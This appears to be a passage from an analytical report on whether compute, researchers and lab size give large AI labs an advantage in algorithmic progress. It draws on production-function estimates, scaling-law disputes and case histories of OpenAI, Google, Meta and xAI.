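| PTD-P | Splitting training across many chips | 2021 | Negligible | 479 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | Balancing model size and data | 2022 | 1.1 × 10²³ | Not known |
| FlashAttention | Faster calculation | 2022 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.5 |
| DeepSeekMoE | Using part of the model at a time | 2024 | 1.2 × 10²³ | Not known |
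| Multi-token prediction | Predicting several tokens at once | 2024 | 3.9 × 10²³ | Not known |

One H100 running at peak speed could repeat the original Transformer experiments in about eleven hours. The multi-token prediction experiments used the most compute of any in the catalogue. Small, the hypothetical lab with 80,000 H100-equivalents, could repeat them in about 80 minutes at peak speed, or a few hours in practice.

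Nine of the innovations required negligible computation. Many of these are faster ways to do the same mathematics, so researchers could test them without training a whole model. Some still needed a lot of hardware, because a method for coordinating hundreds of chips is hard to test with only eight.

Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could have developed under a limit on compute. A cap equal to the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have allowed about half, as would a separate hardware cap equal to eight H100s. He concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

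This is good evidence that a lab doesn't need an enormous budget to produce a useful idea, but much weaker evidence that a small lab can produce ideas as quickly as a large one. The catalogue includes only successful methods, and only the experiments in the paper that introduced each one. It leaves out what was spent on ideas that failed and on the larger tests that persuaded Meta and DeepSeek to adopt the ones that worked. It also counts every innovation equally, whether it saved 5% of compute or 90%.

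Among innovations that needed significant compute, the amount used grew 2.5-fold a year, and seven of the eight from 2024 used more than 6 × 10²² FLOP. If the trends continue, the median innovation of this kind will need 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028, and the median hardware will be about 1,000 H100s. A well-funded startup could afford that, but most universities could not. Companies already account for 29 of the 36 innovations.

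Better data may be a larger advantage for rich labs than better algorithms. Only four of Barnett's entries concern data or tokenisation, whereas Epoch AI suspects that most gains in training efficiency come from data. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including practice environments for reinforcement learning. A small lab may be able to afford the experiments behind a new model design but not the data.

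### Innovations that work better at scale

An innovation that costs little to develop may still be worth more to a large lab than to a small one. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without particular innovations and compared the compute needed to reach the same prediction error. Together, the innovations they tested improved efficiency only 7.9-fold.

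Much larger gains appeared when they extrapolated to larger models. Prediction error above an irreducible minimum falls roughly as a power of compute. If it falls as *C*<sup>−a</sup> with an old method and as *C*<sup>−b</sup> with a new one, the old method needs more compute to match the new one by a factor of

$$\text{gain} = k\,C^{\,b/a-1}$$

where *C* is the compute used with the new method and *k* is a constant. When *b* equals *a*, every lab gets the same gain. When *b* is larger, the gain grows with compute. If *b* were 40% larger, for example, a lab with ten times the training compute would gain 2.5 times as much from the new method.

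Gundlach and colleagues found that the advantage of Transformers over LSTMs, the older design they replaced, grew with scale. It was 7.9-fold at a level of error that small models could reach and 29-fold at a lower level of error. Extrapolated to the compute of a notable model in 2023, it was 352-fold. Chinchilla scaling, which corrected an earlier rule that gave large models too little data, added a 3.7-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the 3,360-fold total gain that the researchers estimated. For a model trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of progress may have produced only a 20-fold gain.

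They conclude that algorithmic progress has helped developers with large compute budgets more than those with small budgets. However, their largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI objects that the estimates extrapolate about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. Over that range, small errors in the exponents become large errors in the estimates.

Other evidence on changing exponents is mixed. *Algorithmic progress in language models* allowed exponents to change in some of its fits and found that the changes contributed very little. Mertens and colleagues found that compute had a slightly stronger effect in later periods, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their result is consistent with that of Gundlach and colleagues, who found almost no difference in exponents between a 2017-type Transformer and a modern one, since the 809 models came out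 after the switch from LSTMs was over.

Large and small developers all use Transformers now, so the switch from LSTMs gives neither group a method that the other lacks. It did make a given lead in compute more valuable, because a tenfold increase in compute reduces error more with Transformers than with LSTMs. Large labs would gain a further advantage only from another innovation that increases the benefit of extra compute.

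Large labs may be better placed to find innovations that depend on scale, because a method that works well at large scale can look unimpressive or even harmful in a small experiment. But the two main examples give mixed evidence. Chinchilla took about 10²³ FLOP to establish, while the Transformer, which has by far the larger effect, took 2,600 times less. The compute needed to establish innovations has also fallen relative to the training runs that use them. Gundlach and colleagues cite a figure that the training compute of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year, while Barnett found that the compute used for experiments grew 2.5-fold.

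*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past progress favoured large scales but suggests that growing compute budgets could be the reason. Researchers who expected bigger training runs every year had good reason to look for methods that suited those runs, and might have found different methods on a fixed budget. Barnett also expects scarce compute to push researchers towards methods that use less of it. If they are right, small labs could invent more for models of their own size than the historical record suggests.

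### The dispute over inefficient large models

Some of the highest estimates of efficiency gains come from a simpler method. An analyst picks a level of capability, finds the models that reached it with less and less compute, and draws a line through them. The result depends heavily on the first model. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 matched SpaceXAI's Grok 4 about a month later with a fifth of the training compute. Epoch AI points out that extending that rate over a year gives an absurd 5¹²-fold improvement, or about 244 million-fold.

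One analysis of models from 2023 to 2025 used this method and found that the compute needed for a given score was falling 16-fold a year at the median level of capability, and 57-fold in a weighted average. A critic attributed these high estimates to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and SpaceXAI's Grok 3. Many researchers believe that both companies used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could easily beat them on efficiency without being especially good. The critic wanted separate estimates for catching up with such models and for catching up with the best from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

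When the analyst repeated the calculation without the two models, the weighted average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic accepted that the two models had not driven the result, but noted that removing just two data points had still lowered the average a lot.

The problem remains because the data omit many closed models whose compute is unknown outside the lab. If OpenAI's o1 were included, it would be the first model to reach Grok 3's level, perhaps with less compute. When the data omit an efficient leader and treat a less efficient model as the first, the labs that follow look more inventive than they are.

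Others have used Llama 3.1 405B to argue that secret methods hardly matter. Meta published a detailed account of the model's training, which used conservative methods and about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the model performed nearly as well as the best models of the time. They reason that if the leading labs had much better methods and similar compute, those labs' models should have been far ahead.

But large differences in efficiency can produce small differences in score. In the regression on larger models by Mertens and colleagues, a tenfold increase in compute adds only 0.467 to the log-odds. If a lab's methods were worth five times the compute, it would score 76% when a rival with the same compute scored 70%. Meta could have been several times less efficient than the leaders and still have released a model that looked nearly as good, if it could pay for the compute.

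## Estimates of how researchers and compute combine in AI research

Regressions on finished models estimate how much a larger training run improves a model, but they can't measure how much a lab gains by hiring another thousand researchers or giving its current researchers more chips for experiments. To estimate those gains, economists use a production function, a formula that gives the output of an activity, in this case better algorithms, for any combination of inputs.

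### The research production function

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use this version:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{\phi} F^{\lambda}, \qquad F=\left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}+(1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

*A* is algorithmic efficiency, and *dA/dt* is how fast it rises. *K* is experiment compute and *L* is research labour. *F* combines *K* and *L* into research input, with weight γ on compute. θ is a scaling constant.

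The exponent φ describes how existing algorithms affect the search for new ones. Researchers build on earlier methods, but they also use up the easy improvements. If φ is below 1, each further gain of the same percentage takes more research input than the last.

σ is the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour. At σ = 1 the formula for *F* simplifies to *K*<sup>γ</sup>*L*<sup>1−γ</sup>. λ is the parallelisation penalty, which economists also call the stepping-on-toes parameter, as in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026).

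Suppose a lab's two inputs have equal weights, and set both to 1. The lab then hires ten times as many researchers, just as good as the old ones, without getting any more chips. At σ = 0.5, its research input becomes

$$F=\frac{1}{0.5/1+0.5/10}=\frac{1}{0.55}\approx 1.8$$

The last column of the table applies a parallelisation penalty of λ = 0.5, which means taking the square root.

| Change | σ | Research input | Speed of progress at λ = 0.5 |
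|---|---|---|---|
| 10x researchers | 0.5 | 1.8x | 1.3x |
| 10x researchers | 1 | 3.2x | 1.8x |
| 10x researchers | 2 | 4.3x | 2.1x |
| 10x researchers and 10x compute | Any | 10x | 3.2x |

At σ = 0.5, even an unlimited number of researchers could at most double the lab's research input, because they would all be waiting for the same chips. At σ = 1 or above, there is no such limit.

The last row matters most for comparing large labs with small ones. Large, the hypothetical lab with ten times Small's compute and ten times its researchers, has ten times the research input for any value of σ. If the two labs started with the same algorithms and kept their discoveries to themselves, Large's algorithms would at first improve ten times as fast at λ = 1, but only 1.6 times as fast at λ = 0.2. σ matters more for labs that have much more of one input than the other, such as a startup with excellent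 researchers and few chips.

### The weight on each input

Real labs may depend more on one input than the other, unlike in the example with equal weights. One way to estimate the weights is to look at spending. A lab that wants the most progress for its money will shift its budget between chips and researchers until an extra dollar on either adds the same amount of progress. At that point, compute's share of spending equals its elasticity, the percentage rise in research input from 1% more compute.

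In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) guess that compute makes up 59–75% of research spending at frontier labs, and use 67%. MiniMax's accounts suggest about 75%, the top of that range. There is little other data to check the guess against. Epoch AI broke down the spending of three AI companies, but could not separate staff costs from other expenses at Anthropic, the only frontier lab among them.

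*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) gives compute a weight of only 0.20, meaning that a 1% rise in compute raises output by 0.2%. The weight comes from US statistics showing that research and development organisations pay their employees about 80% of the value they add. It fits the long-run growth of AI papers and patents well, since these have doubled every ten years while computing capacity has doubled about every two. But most of the organisations in those statistics don't train large AI models, and the benchmark scores in the study rose much faster than the number of papers, doubling every two and a half to three years.

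*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) provides a third estimate, based on 136 computer vision models that classify images or locate objects in them. In the pooled results, 1% more compute was associated with 0.15–0.18% faster progress, and 1% more human capital with 0.28–0.30%. Compute's weight is therefore about 0.34–0.37.

The next table shows how much research input a lab would gain under each estimate at σ = 1, before any parallelisation penalty.

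| Source of the weight | Weight on compute | 10x researchers | 10x compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Douglas and Verstyuk | 0.20 | 6.3x | 1.6x |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.34–0.37 | 4.3–4.5x | 2.2–2.4x |
| Ho and Whitfill | 0.67 | 2.1x | 4.7x |

Spending by today's leading labs is probably the best guide to how much compute matters relative to researchers at those labs. It may understate the importance of compute, because a lab that can't get all the chips it wants at the going price would gain more from an extra chip than the chip costs. With a weight of 0.67 on compute, a startup with a leading lab's staff but a tenth of its experiment compute would have about a fifth of its research input. A startup with the same compute but a tenth of the staff would have almost half.

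The computer vision study also gives a rough idea of λ. Its two elasticities add up to between 0.42 and 0.47, so ten times as much of both inputs would make progress 2.6 to 3 times as fast. However, Besiroglu and colleagues measured human capital with a model that predicts how well researchers' papers will do, and this measure has no natural unit, so rescaling it would change the sum. The elasticities also describe individual projects, whereas a lab can run many at once.

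### Estimating σ from wages and chip prices

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ for frontier labs by studying how they responded to changing prices. If compute becomes cheaper relative to labour, a lab that can easily replace one with the other will buy much more compute per researcher. A lab that needs the two in fixed proportions will hardly change its mix. For a lab that keeps its costs as low as possible, the production function implies that

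$$\ln\frac{K}{L} = \text{constant} + \sigma \ln\frac{w}{r}$$

where *w* is the wage and *r* is the price of a unit of compute. The slope of this line is σ. At σ = 2, a 10% rise in wages relative to compute prices would lead a lab to use 21% more compute per researcher. At σ = 0.5, it would use about 5% more.

Whitfill and Wu fitted the line to 27 firm-years, each covering one company in one year. The data run to 2024, starting in 2014 for DeepMind, 2016 for OpenAI, 2022 for Anthropic and 2023 for DeepSeek, although these ranges add up to only 25 firm-years. The regression allows for lasting differences between the companies, so the estimate comes from changes within each company over time. The estimate was σ = 2.58, which would make compute and labour easy to substitute for each other.

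They then tried a version in which the second input was the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run. As frontier models get larger, a useful experiment may have to get larger too, so the same chips pay for fewer of them. They defined the number of experiments as

$$E = x\,\frac{K}{T}$$

where *T* is the lab's training compute. The constant *x* allows for experiments smaller than the full training run. If researchers can learn what they need from runs a thousandth of the size, *x* is 1,000. Putting *E* in place of *K* adds training compute to the regression as a control. The estimate of σ then fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers would be useless without extra experiments.

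The same history can produce both answers. Suppose a lab's wages stay constant while the price of compute falls tenfold. The lab keeps the same staff, makes its main training run 100 times larger and uses 100 times as much compute for experiments. Compute per researcher has risen 100-fold in response to a tenfold change in relative prices, so σ = ln 100 / ln 10 = 2.

If we instead count experiments that are one-hundredth of the size of the main training run, each one uses 100 times as much compute as before at a tenth of the price, so it costs ten times as much. The lab still runs as many of these experiments per researcher as it did before. The higher cost per experiment has not changed that ratio, so σ = 0.

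Something similar happened at real labs. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, but training runs grew so quickly that near-frontier experiments became more expensive.

### How far to trust the estimates

The table shows what happened when Whitfill and Wu changed the sample or the method.

| Sample or method | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
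| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to isolate price changes | 2.77 | 0.13 |

The raw-compute estimate is less stable than Whitfill and Wu suggest when they describe the results as qualitatively similar in every case. It drops below 1, the dividing line between substitutes and complements, when compute prices are calculated differently, and it is too imprecise to rule out 1 from 2020 onwards.

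The two main estimates differ by more than noise in the data can explain. Whitfill and Wu calculated wider standard errors to allow for their guesses about the data, and the 95% ranges still don't overlap. The range is roughly 1.3 to 3.9 when the model uses raw compute and ends at about 0.7 when it uses near-frontier experiments, so the answer depends on which version of the model is right.

The weakest figures are those for experiment compute. Labs don't publish them, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that every lab in every year used one-third as much compute for research as for training, a ratio they took from a press report on OpenAI's spending in 2024. Denain and Wu later estimated that OpenAI spent over nine times as much on other R&D compute as on final training runs that year. The two estimates may differ because the press report counted many unreleased models as training.

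If the ratio were wrong by the same factor every year, the error would change only the constant in the regression and would not bias the estimate of σ. But if labs used a growing share of their compute for experiments as chips got cheaper, the estimate of σ based on raw compute would be too low.

The assumption is a bigger problem when the model counts near-frontier experiments. If *K* is always a third of *T*, the number of experiments never changes. The left side of the regression becomes ln *T* − ln 3 − ln *L*, and the regression already controls for ln *T*, so only headcount remains to be explained. The estimate near zero therefore shows only that headcount hardly changed with relative wages after controlling for training compute, and gives no information about how many experiments the labs ran.

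The other inputs are rough too. Headcounts include staff who do no research. Whitfill and Wu had good wage data for DeepMind up to 2023 and OpenAI up to 2018, and filled in the rest from job adverts, visa records and salary websites. They also had to guess which chips each lab was renting. For years when a lab released no major model, they used its training compute figure from the previous year.

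Chip prices also fell through most of the period in which labs grew and discovered that larger models worked better. A lab that scaled up because of that discovery would look as if it were responding to cheaper chips. Using local wages to isolate price changes helps only if those wages were not otherwise connected to the labs' use of compute.

### Whether experiments have to grow with the frontier

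Whitfill and Wu see merits in both versions. The raw-compute version relies on better data, but if it were correct, controlling for training compute should not have changed the estimate of σ.

Some outside evidence suggests that experiments need to grow with frontier models. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* reports that the improvements that help most at large scale take the most compute to find and validate. But the Transformer's original experiments, which used little compute, and the trend in Barnett's catalogue suggest that the size of experiments is less closely tied to the size of frontier models.

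Researchers may also get better at predicting large-scale results from small runs, which would raise *x*. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists this as one of several ways around a compute shortage, along with making experiments use less compute and choosing research that needs fewer experiments.

Large's advantage over Small depends heavily on σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute. If both labs spend the same fraction of their R&D compute on experiments, they can run the same number of near-frontier experiments for models of their own size, because Large has ten times as much compute but its training runs are also ten times larger. Large's only advantage in research input is then its tenfold staff. With equal weights and σ = 0.5, that is worth 1.8x, or 1.3x after a parallelisation penalty of λ = 0.5. At σ = 0, if experiments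 are the scarce input, the extra staff give Large no advantage. Its models would still be better because it trains them with more compute, but its algorithms would improve no faster than Small's.

If Small wants methods for models as large as Large's, however, it could run only a tenth as many relevant experiments, and at a low σ its talented staff could do little to make up for the shortfall. A startup's prospects therefore depend partly on whether it can do its research on small models.

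### Other evidence on substitution

Besiroglu and colleagues also estimated σ for computer vision and found values close to 1. Their approximation is most accurate near 1, so it would be less reliable if the true value were far from 1. Their compute figures are for training the models themselves. More training compute makes a model more accurate even without a better design, so the estimate mixes the value of compute for research with its value for training.

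AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* guessed that progress might be 2 to 20 times faster if research labour became abundant while compute stayed limited, but stressed how uncertain they were. They expected the extra labour to help by eliminating bugs, improving experimental design and stopping unpromising runs early. With equal weights on labour and compute, unlimited labour and no parallelisation penalty, a maximum speed-up of 2x corresponds to an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5, and one of 20x to σ = 0.81.

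AI models now do some AI research, so researchers can test the effect of extra labour without hiring anyone. One test in *TasteVal* (2026) made Anthropic's Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments instead of sitting idle, which raised the total cost by 53%. The model was an estimated 1.38 times as compute-efficient, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may not have helped.

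Models that do research also blur the line between the two inputs. Whitfill and Wu assumed that AI did no research before 2025, but their model allows for labs that use it later:

$$L = H + \frac{A\,K_{\text{inf}}}{c}$$

*H* is the human staff, *K*<sub>inf</sub> is the compute used to run AI researchers, and *c* is the compute needed to run one AI researcher that can fully replace a human. A lab with many chips can then use them for research labour as well as experiments, so its headcount matters less.

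This is already changing how labs use their compute. In July 2026, OpenAI said that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. But AI agents may run out of useful ideas sooner than human researchers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a METR test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept finding more, at about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed.

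Differences in ability between researchers add to the uncertainty. Besiroglu and colleagues allowed for these differences in their measure of human capital, but Whitfill and Wu count ten average researchers the same as ten exceptional ones in their production function. A thousand mediocre researchers may never have an idea that one brilliant researcher has. If a startup's staff are much better than a large lab's average, headcount will understate the startup's research labour.

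### The return to research

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham and colleagues avoid estimating σ and λ separately by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They call this ratio the return to research and use it to work out when AI progress could accelerate without any growth in outside inputs.

If efficiency grows at a steady rate, the production function gives

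$$\text{return to research} = \frac{g_A}{g_R} = \frac{\lambda}{1-\phi}$$

where *g*<sub>A</sub> and *g*<sub>R</sub> are the two growth rates, measured in logarithms. Research effort includes researchers, experiment compute and the compute for running AI researchers. Its growth rate is the average for these inputs, weighted by spending. At a return of 1, permanently doubling research effort would eventually make algorithms twice as efficient as they would otherwise have been.

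Cunningham and colleagues cite growth of 2–3x a year in frontier labs' staff and about 3.3x a year in the world's stock of AI chips. If staff account for a third of spending and compute for the rest, research effort grows by 2.8–3.2x a year. This leaves out the cost of running AI researchers, for which they found no data. The estimates of algorithmic progress that they cite vary much more:

| What the estimate covers | Yearly growth in efficiency | Return to research |
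|---|---|---|
| Pre-training of small models | 1.5x | 0.35–0.39 |
| Pre-training at frontier scale | 2.5x | 0.79–0.89 |
| Pre-training, an earlier estimate | 3x | 0.95–1.07 |
| All stages of training, lower estimate | 3.5x | 1.08–1.22 |
| All stages of training, higher estimate | 10x | 1.98–2.24 |

Cunningham and colleagues use 3x growth for both algorithms and research effort, which gives a return of exactly 1. With a weight of 0.67 on compute, Ho and Whitfill get a return of 0.96 from OpenAI's growth between 2022 and 2025. OpenAI's compute grew about 3.7x a year and its staff 2.3x, while algorithms across the field became 3x more efficient a year.

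These calculations can't show whether a large lab has an advantage over a small one. Ho and Whitfill's figure compares the whole field's progress with OpenAI's effort alone. OpenAI's researchers use ideas from universities and rival labs, and nobody has good figures for all the work behind those ideas. Academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would lower the growth rate of effort and raise the estimated return.

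Growth rates would be a poor measure of the effect of size even if the labs borrowed nothing from each other. Suppose Large and Small each triple their research effort every year, and Large's effort is always ten times Small's. If φ is below 1, both labs' algorithms eventually improve at the same percentage rate, because Large has already used up more of the easy improvements. Small's methods then stay about 2.1 years behind Large's, because Small's research effort takes ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1 years to grow tenfold and reach Large's current level.

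If Small could instead copy everything immediately, it would have no lag, and the field could still grow at the same rate. Telling the two cases apart would require knowing which methods each lab uses and where they came from. Some labs with less than a tenth of the leaders' compute have released models less than a year behind the leaders'. That gap is much smaller than the example predicts for labs that share nothing, even before counting the advantage of larger training runs.

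Labs also scaled up compute over this period while their algorithms improved, so some of the apparent algorithmic progress may have depended on the added compute. The large gap between the estimates for small and frontier models fits this explanation.

### What the labs could measure

The labs could fill many of these gaps. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish the training compute of models released since 2024 and the shares of R&D spending that go to people, data, experiments and running AI researchers. They also ask for staff counts that separate researchers from engineers and show seniority, and for spending on experiments by research area over time. Total R&D spending would help too, but only with a suitable price index, because compute prices are falling quickly while wages aren't.

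Much of this information probably exists already. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) rates reporting compute by use as moderately to highly feasible, because frontier companies need to track compute closely to control costs and plan data centres. The main difficulty is agreeing on categories. For example, a training run might begin as an experiment and end up producing a released model.

Even perfect accounts would not show how much staff and chips contribute to progress, because labs give more of both to the projects they expect to succeed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore suggest an experiment in which a lab randomly varies the amounts of labour and experiment compute its teams receive. Comparing teams that had extra researchers, extra compute or both would show how well each input makes up for a shortage of the other. Ho and Whitfill propose a similar test with random compute budgets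 for individual researchers.

Such an experiment would be expensive, though less so with AI labour in place of people. Teams in the same lab also share code and results, so a discovery by a well-supplied team could help the others and hide part of the difference between them. Testing whether methods work at frontier scale would require enough compute for a frontier training run, which only a few companies have.

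The easiest proposal to carry out is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers and the same compute, twice the compute and the same researchers, and twice as much of both.

The answers would be enough to estimate all three main quantities. Suppose a manager says 1.2x for doubling researchers, 1.3x for doubling compute and 1.7x for doubling both. Doubling both inputs doubles research input whatever σ is, so λ = log₂ 1.7 ≈ 0.77. If σ were 1, the first two answers would multiply to give the third. Their product is only 1.56, so σ is below 1 and the inputs are complements. Solving the production function gives σ of about 0.5 and a weight on compute of just under 0.6.

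The managers' answers would still be guesses about a situation they have never seen. A manager with twice the staff could also keep using discoveries from the rest of the lab, so the answers might not apply if the whole lab doubled in size. Managers would also have a reason to exaggerate if they thought their answers might affect next year's budget.

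## Histories of labs that caught up or fell behind

Some AI labs have had plenty of chips but few researchers, and some with large staffs have still fallen behind. Labs that grew usually gained money, talent and compute together, so their histories can't separate the effects of each as a controlled experiment could. They are still useful evidence, because the labs sometimes differed in size much more than today's leading labs do, and their ranking changed several times.

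### How OpenAI overtook Google

Google researchers invented the Transformer in 2017, and one of them, Noam Shazeer, was talking that year about models with a trillion parameters. But OpenAI built GPT-3, released ChatGPT in November 2022 and took the lead with GPT-4 in March 2023.

OpenAI had far fewer AI staff than Google or Amazon when they were trying to keep pace with it. Olson (2023), in *Amazon, Google Scramble To Keep Pace With OpenAI Despite Huge AI Teams*, reported 154 at OpenAI, 4,970 at Google and 10,113 at Amazon. The counts came from Glass.ai, an analytics startup that searched company websites and LinkedIn profiles. They exaggerate the difference in effort on language models, because large companies also employ AI specialists for other work, such as Amazon's product recommendations and warehouse logistics. Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI's Tiny Army vs Meta-Google's Dream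 Team* made a narrower comparison, reporting that DeepMind, then a separate lab within Google's parent company, had over 1,000 employees, almost three times as many as OpenAI.

The difference in compute is harder to judge. Google had far more in total, but split it among many researchers. David Luan, who ran engineering at OpenAI and later led Google's work on large language models, explained in Latent Space's *Why Google failed to make GPT-3* how Google divided its chips. Google Brain, one of the company's two main AI groups, gave its researchers credits to spend on chips, at prices that depended on supply and demand. Anyone planning a very large training run had to persuade 19 or 20 colleagues to give up their own work. OpenAI concentrated on a few big projects. Luan thought Google would have won easily if it had given Shazeer half its chips.

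If a company splits 100,000 chips equally among 200 teams, each team gets 500. A startup that puts all 5,000 of its chips into one project has ten times as much compute for it as any of those teams. A company's total compute can therefore be a poor guide to the size of the model it can train.

Luan had helped build OpenAI's models, so he had a reason to praise its approach. But Demis Hassabis, who led DeepMind, later described a similar problem at Google. *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes him as saying that even Google didn't have enough compute for two frontier projects. This was one reason Google merged Brain and DeepMind in April 2023.

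Another common explanation is that Google was too cautious about products. Olson argues that OpenAI could launch ChatGPT quickly because it didn't have the layers of engineers and product managers that slow down a large company. *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* (Kan, Brookhart et al., 2026) adds that DeepMind had a chatbot a year before ChatGPT, but Google held it back for fear of disrupting its main business. This would explain why Google released a chatbot late, but not why OpenAI was first to build GPT-3. It also means Google may have been closer to OpenAI in capability than its products suggested.

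OpenAI also benefited from former Google researchers. The Information reported that OpenAI hired at least five Google AI employees in the months before ChatGPT's release, and that they were instrumental in getting it ready. Business Insider found all five in the acknowledgments of OpenAI's launch announcement. They were a significant addition to a team of about 150, and they brought experience from a much larger research organisation.

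### Google's two recoveries

The merger did not help Google immediately. According to Victor in *How Google is Planning to Beat OpenAI*, the two groups had different cultures and separate code, and hundreds of people were working on the first Gemini models by the summer of 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that the rush to match ChatGPT had left some staff demoralised.

Google took until November 2025 to produce a model that many observers considered the best in the world. Fortune (2025) reported that Gemini 3 won immediate praise for its reasoning and coding. Over the previous three years, even a former Google chief executive had said the company was behind. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to Gemini 3 by declaring a "code red", the same phrase Google's managers had used after ChatGPT's release.

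Hassabis credits the recovery to pooling talent and compute, and to releasing products quickly again. Google co-founder Sergey Brin also came back to work on the models and told staff that 60 hours a week was the "sweet spot" for productivity. But DeepMind's compute was also growing quickly, nearly fourfold in 2025 alone. Because management improved while compute grew, the recovery is weak evidence for either explanation on its own.

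Google then fell behind again. It released no model above its cheaper Flash line for more than seven months in 2026, and Kan and colleagues say it quietly cancelled Gemini 3.5 Pro. On August 5, it replaced DeepMind's leadership. Hassabis gave up day-to-day management, and Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left with three other senior researchers to found a startup. Shazeer, who had returned to Google, had already left, along with many of Gemini's best reinforcement learning specialists.

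Two days later, Kan and colleagues argued that DeepMind was no longer a frontier lab. They blamed bureaucracy, the loss of talent and a lack of conviction about AI. Their most concrete evidence was that Google was selling more than 20% of its TPU chips directly to Anthropic between the third quarter of 2026 and the end of 2027, on top of the many it rented out. They gave Google no chance of reaching the top again.

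The forecast proved wrong in less than eight weeks. On September 30, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, which Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) ranked level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026) reported that Google first gave the model only to a small group of cybersecurity partners. In late October, Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on Artificial Analysis' index, one point ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026).

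Google was already promoting Gemini 4 when Kan and colleagues wrote, and eight weeks is a short time to develop a flagship model, so Google had probably done much of the work under the old leadership and in the culture they criticised. Their account of the departures may be accurate, but it did not predict the next model. Axios' *How Google plans to win the AI war* (2026) had noted in May that opinions about the race often shift to favour whichever company has just released an impressive model. Explanations based on a lab's culture are especially prone to this, because almost any large company has some bureaucracy to blame after a bad year.

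The recovery fits the view that a large supply of compute helps a lab survive mistakes and the loss of senior staff. But it is too early to tell how much the departures will hurt Google, since the researchers may have contributed a lot to Gemini 4 before they left.

### Meta's fall and rebuilding

Meta came close to the frontier with Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, but Llama 4 disappointed in April 2025 and the company fell more than a year behind. A shortage of chips is an unlikely cause. According to Epoch AI, Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, more than OpenAI rented in total. Even if only about half of them were used for frontier AI, that was still a lot of compute.

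Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, responded by investing $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, and putting Scale AI's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of Meta's new AI effort. He offered researchers very large pay packages, hand-delivered soup to some of them, and promised the new lab "industry-leading levels of compute". Meta also began renting more chips from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. It retreated from its commitment to open-weight models, and Epoch AI cites reports that it considered abandoning Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, for a closed one.

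Muse Spark, the rebuilt lab's first model, closed most of the gap in April 2026. By August, Meta was releasing models that performed competitively at much lower prices, Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* reported. A Meta employee told Axios that the company still felt behind the leading labs. In October, Meta's Muse Wonder scored nine points below Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis index.

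Meta's history shows that a lab can waste a large supply of compute and fall behind, and that a rich company can repair much of the damage within a year. It's difficult to tell what caused the recovery, because Meta replaced its managers, hired new researchers and gave the lab more compute in the same period. Catching up is also easier than leading, since Meta's new staff already knew much of what had worked at other labs.

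### xAI's bet on chips

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 and tried to catch up by building data centres faster than anyone else. The company built Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 chips in Memphis, in 122 days. Sacra's *Why SpaceX acquired xAI* ranks xAI ahead of every AI lab except Google in the compute it owned, though OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent theirs. xAI's models ranked only fifth in adoption.

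SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the prospectus for its stock market listing after it acquired xAI, reports $12.7 billion of capital expenditure on AI in 2025, four times the AI division's revenue, and another $7.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

This did produce competitive models. According to the prospectus, Grok reached frontier-level performance on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, within two years of its first release, faster than other leading developers. That is only one benchmark, chosen by a company selling its shares. A lab founded in 2023 could also start from methods that its rivals had spent years finding. Still, few companies have come so close to the frontier so quickly.

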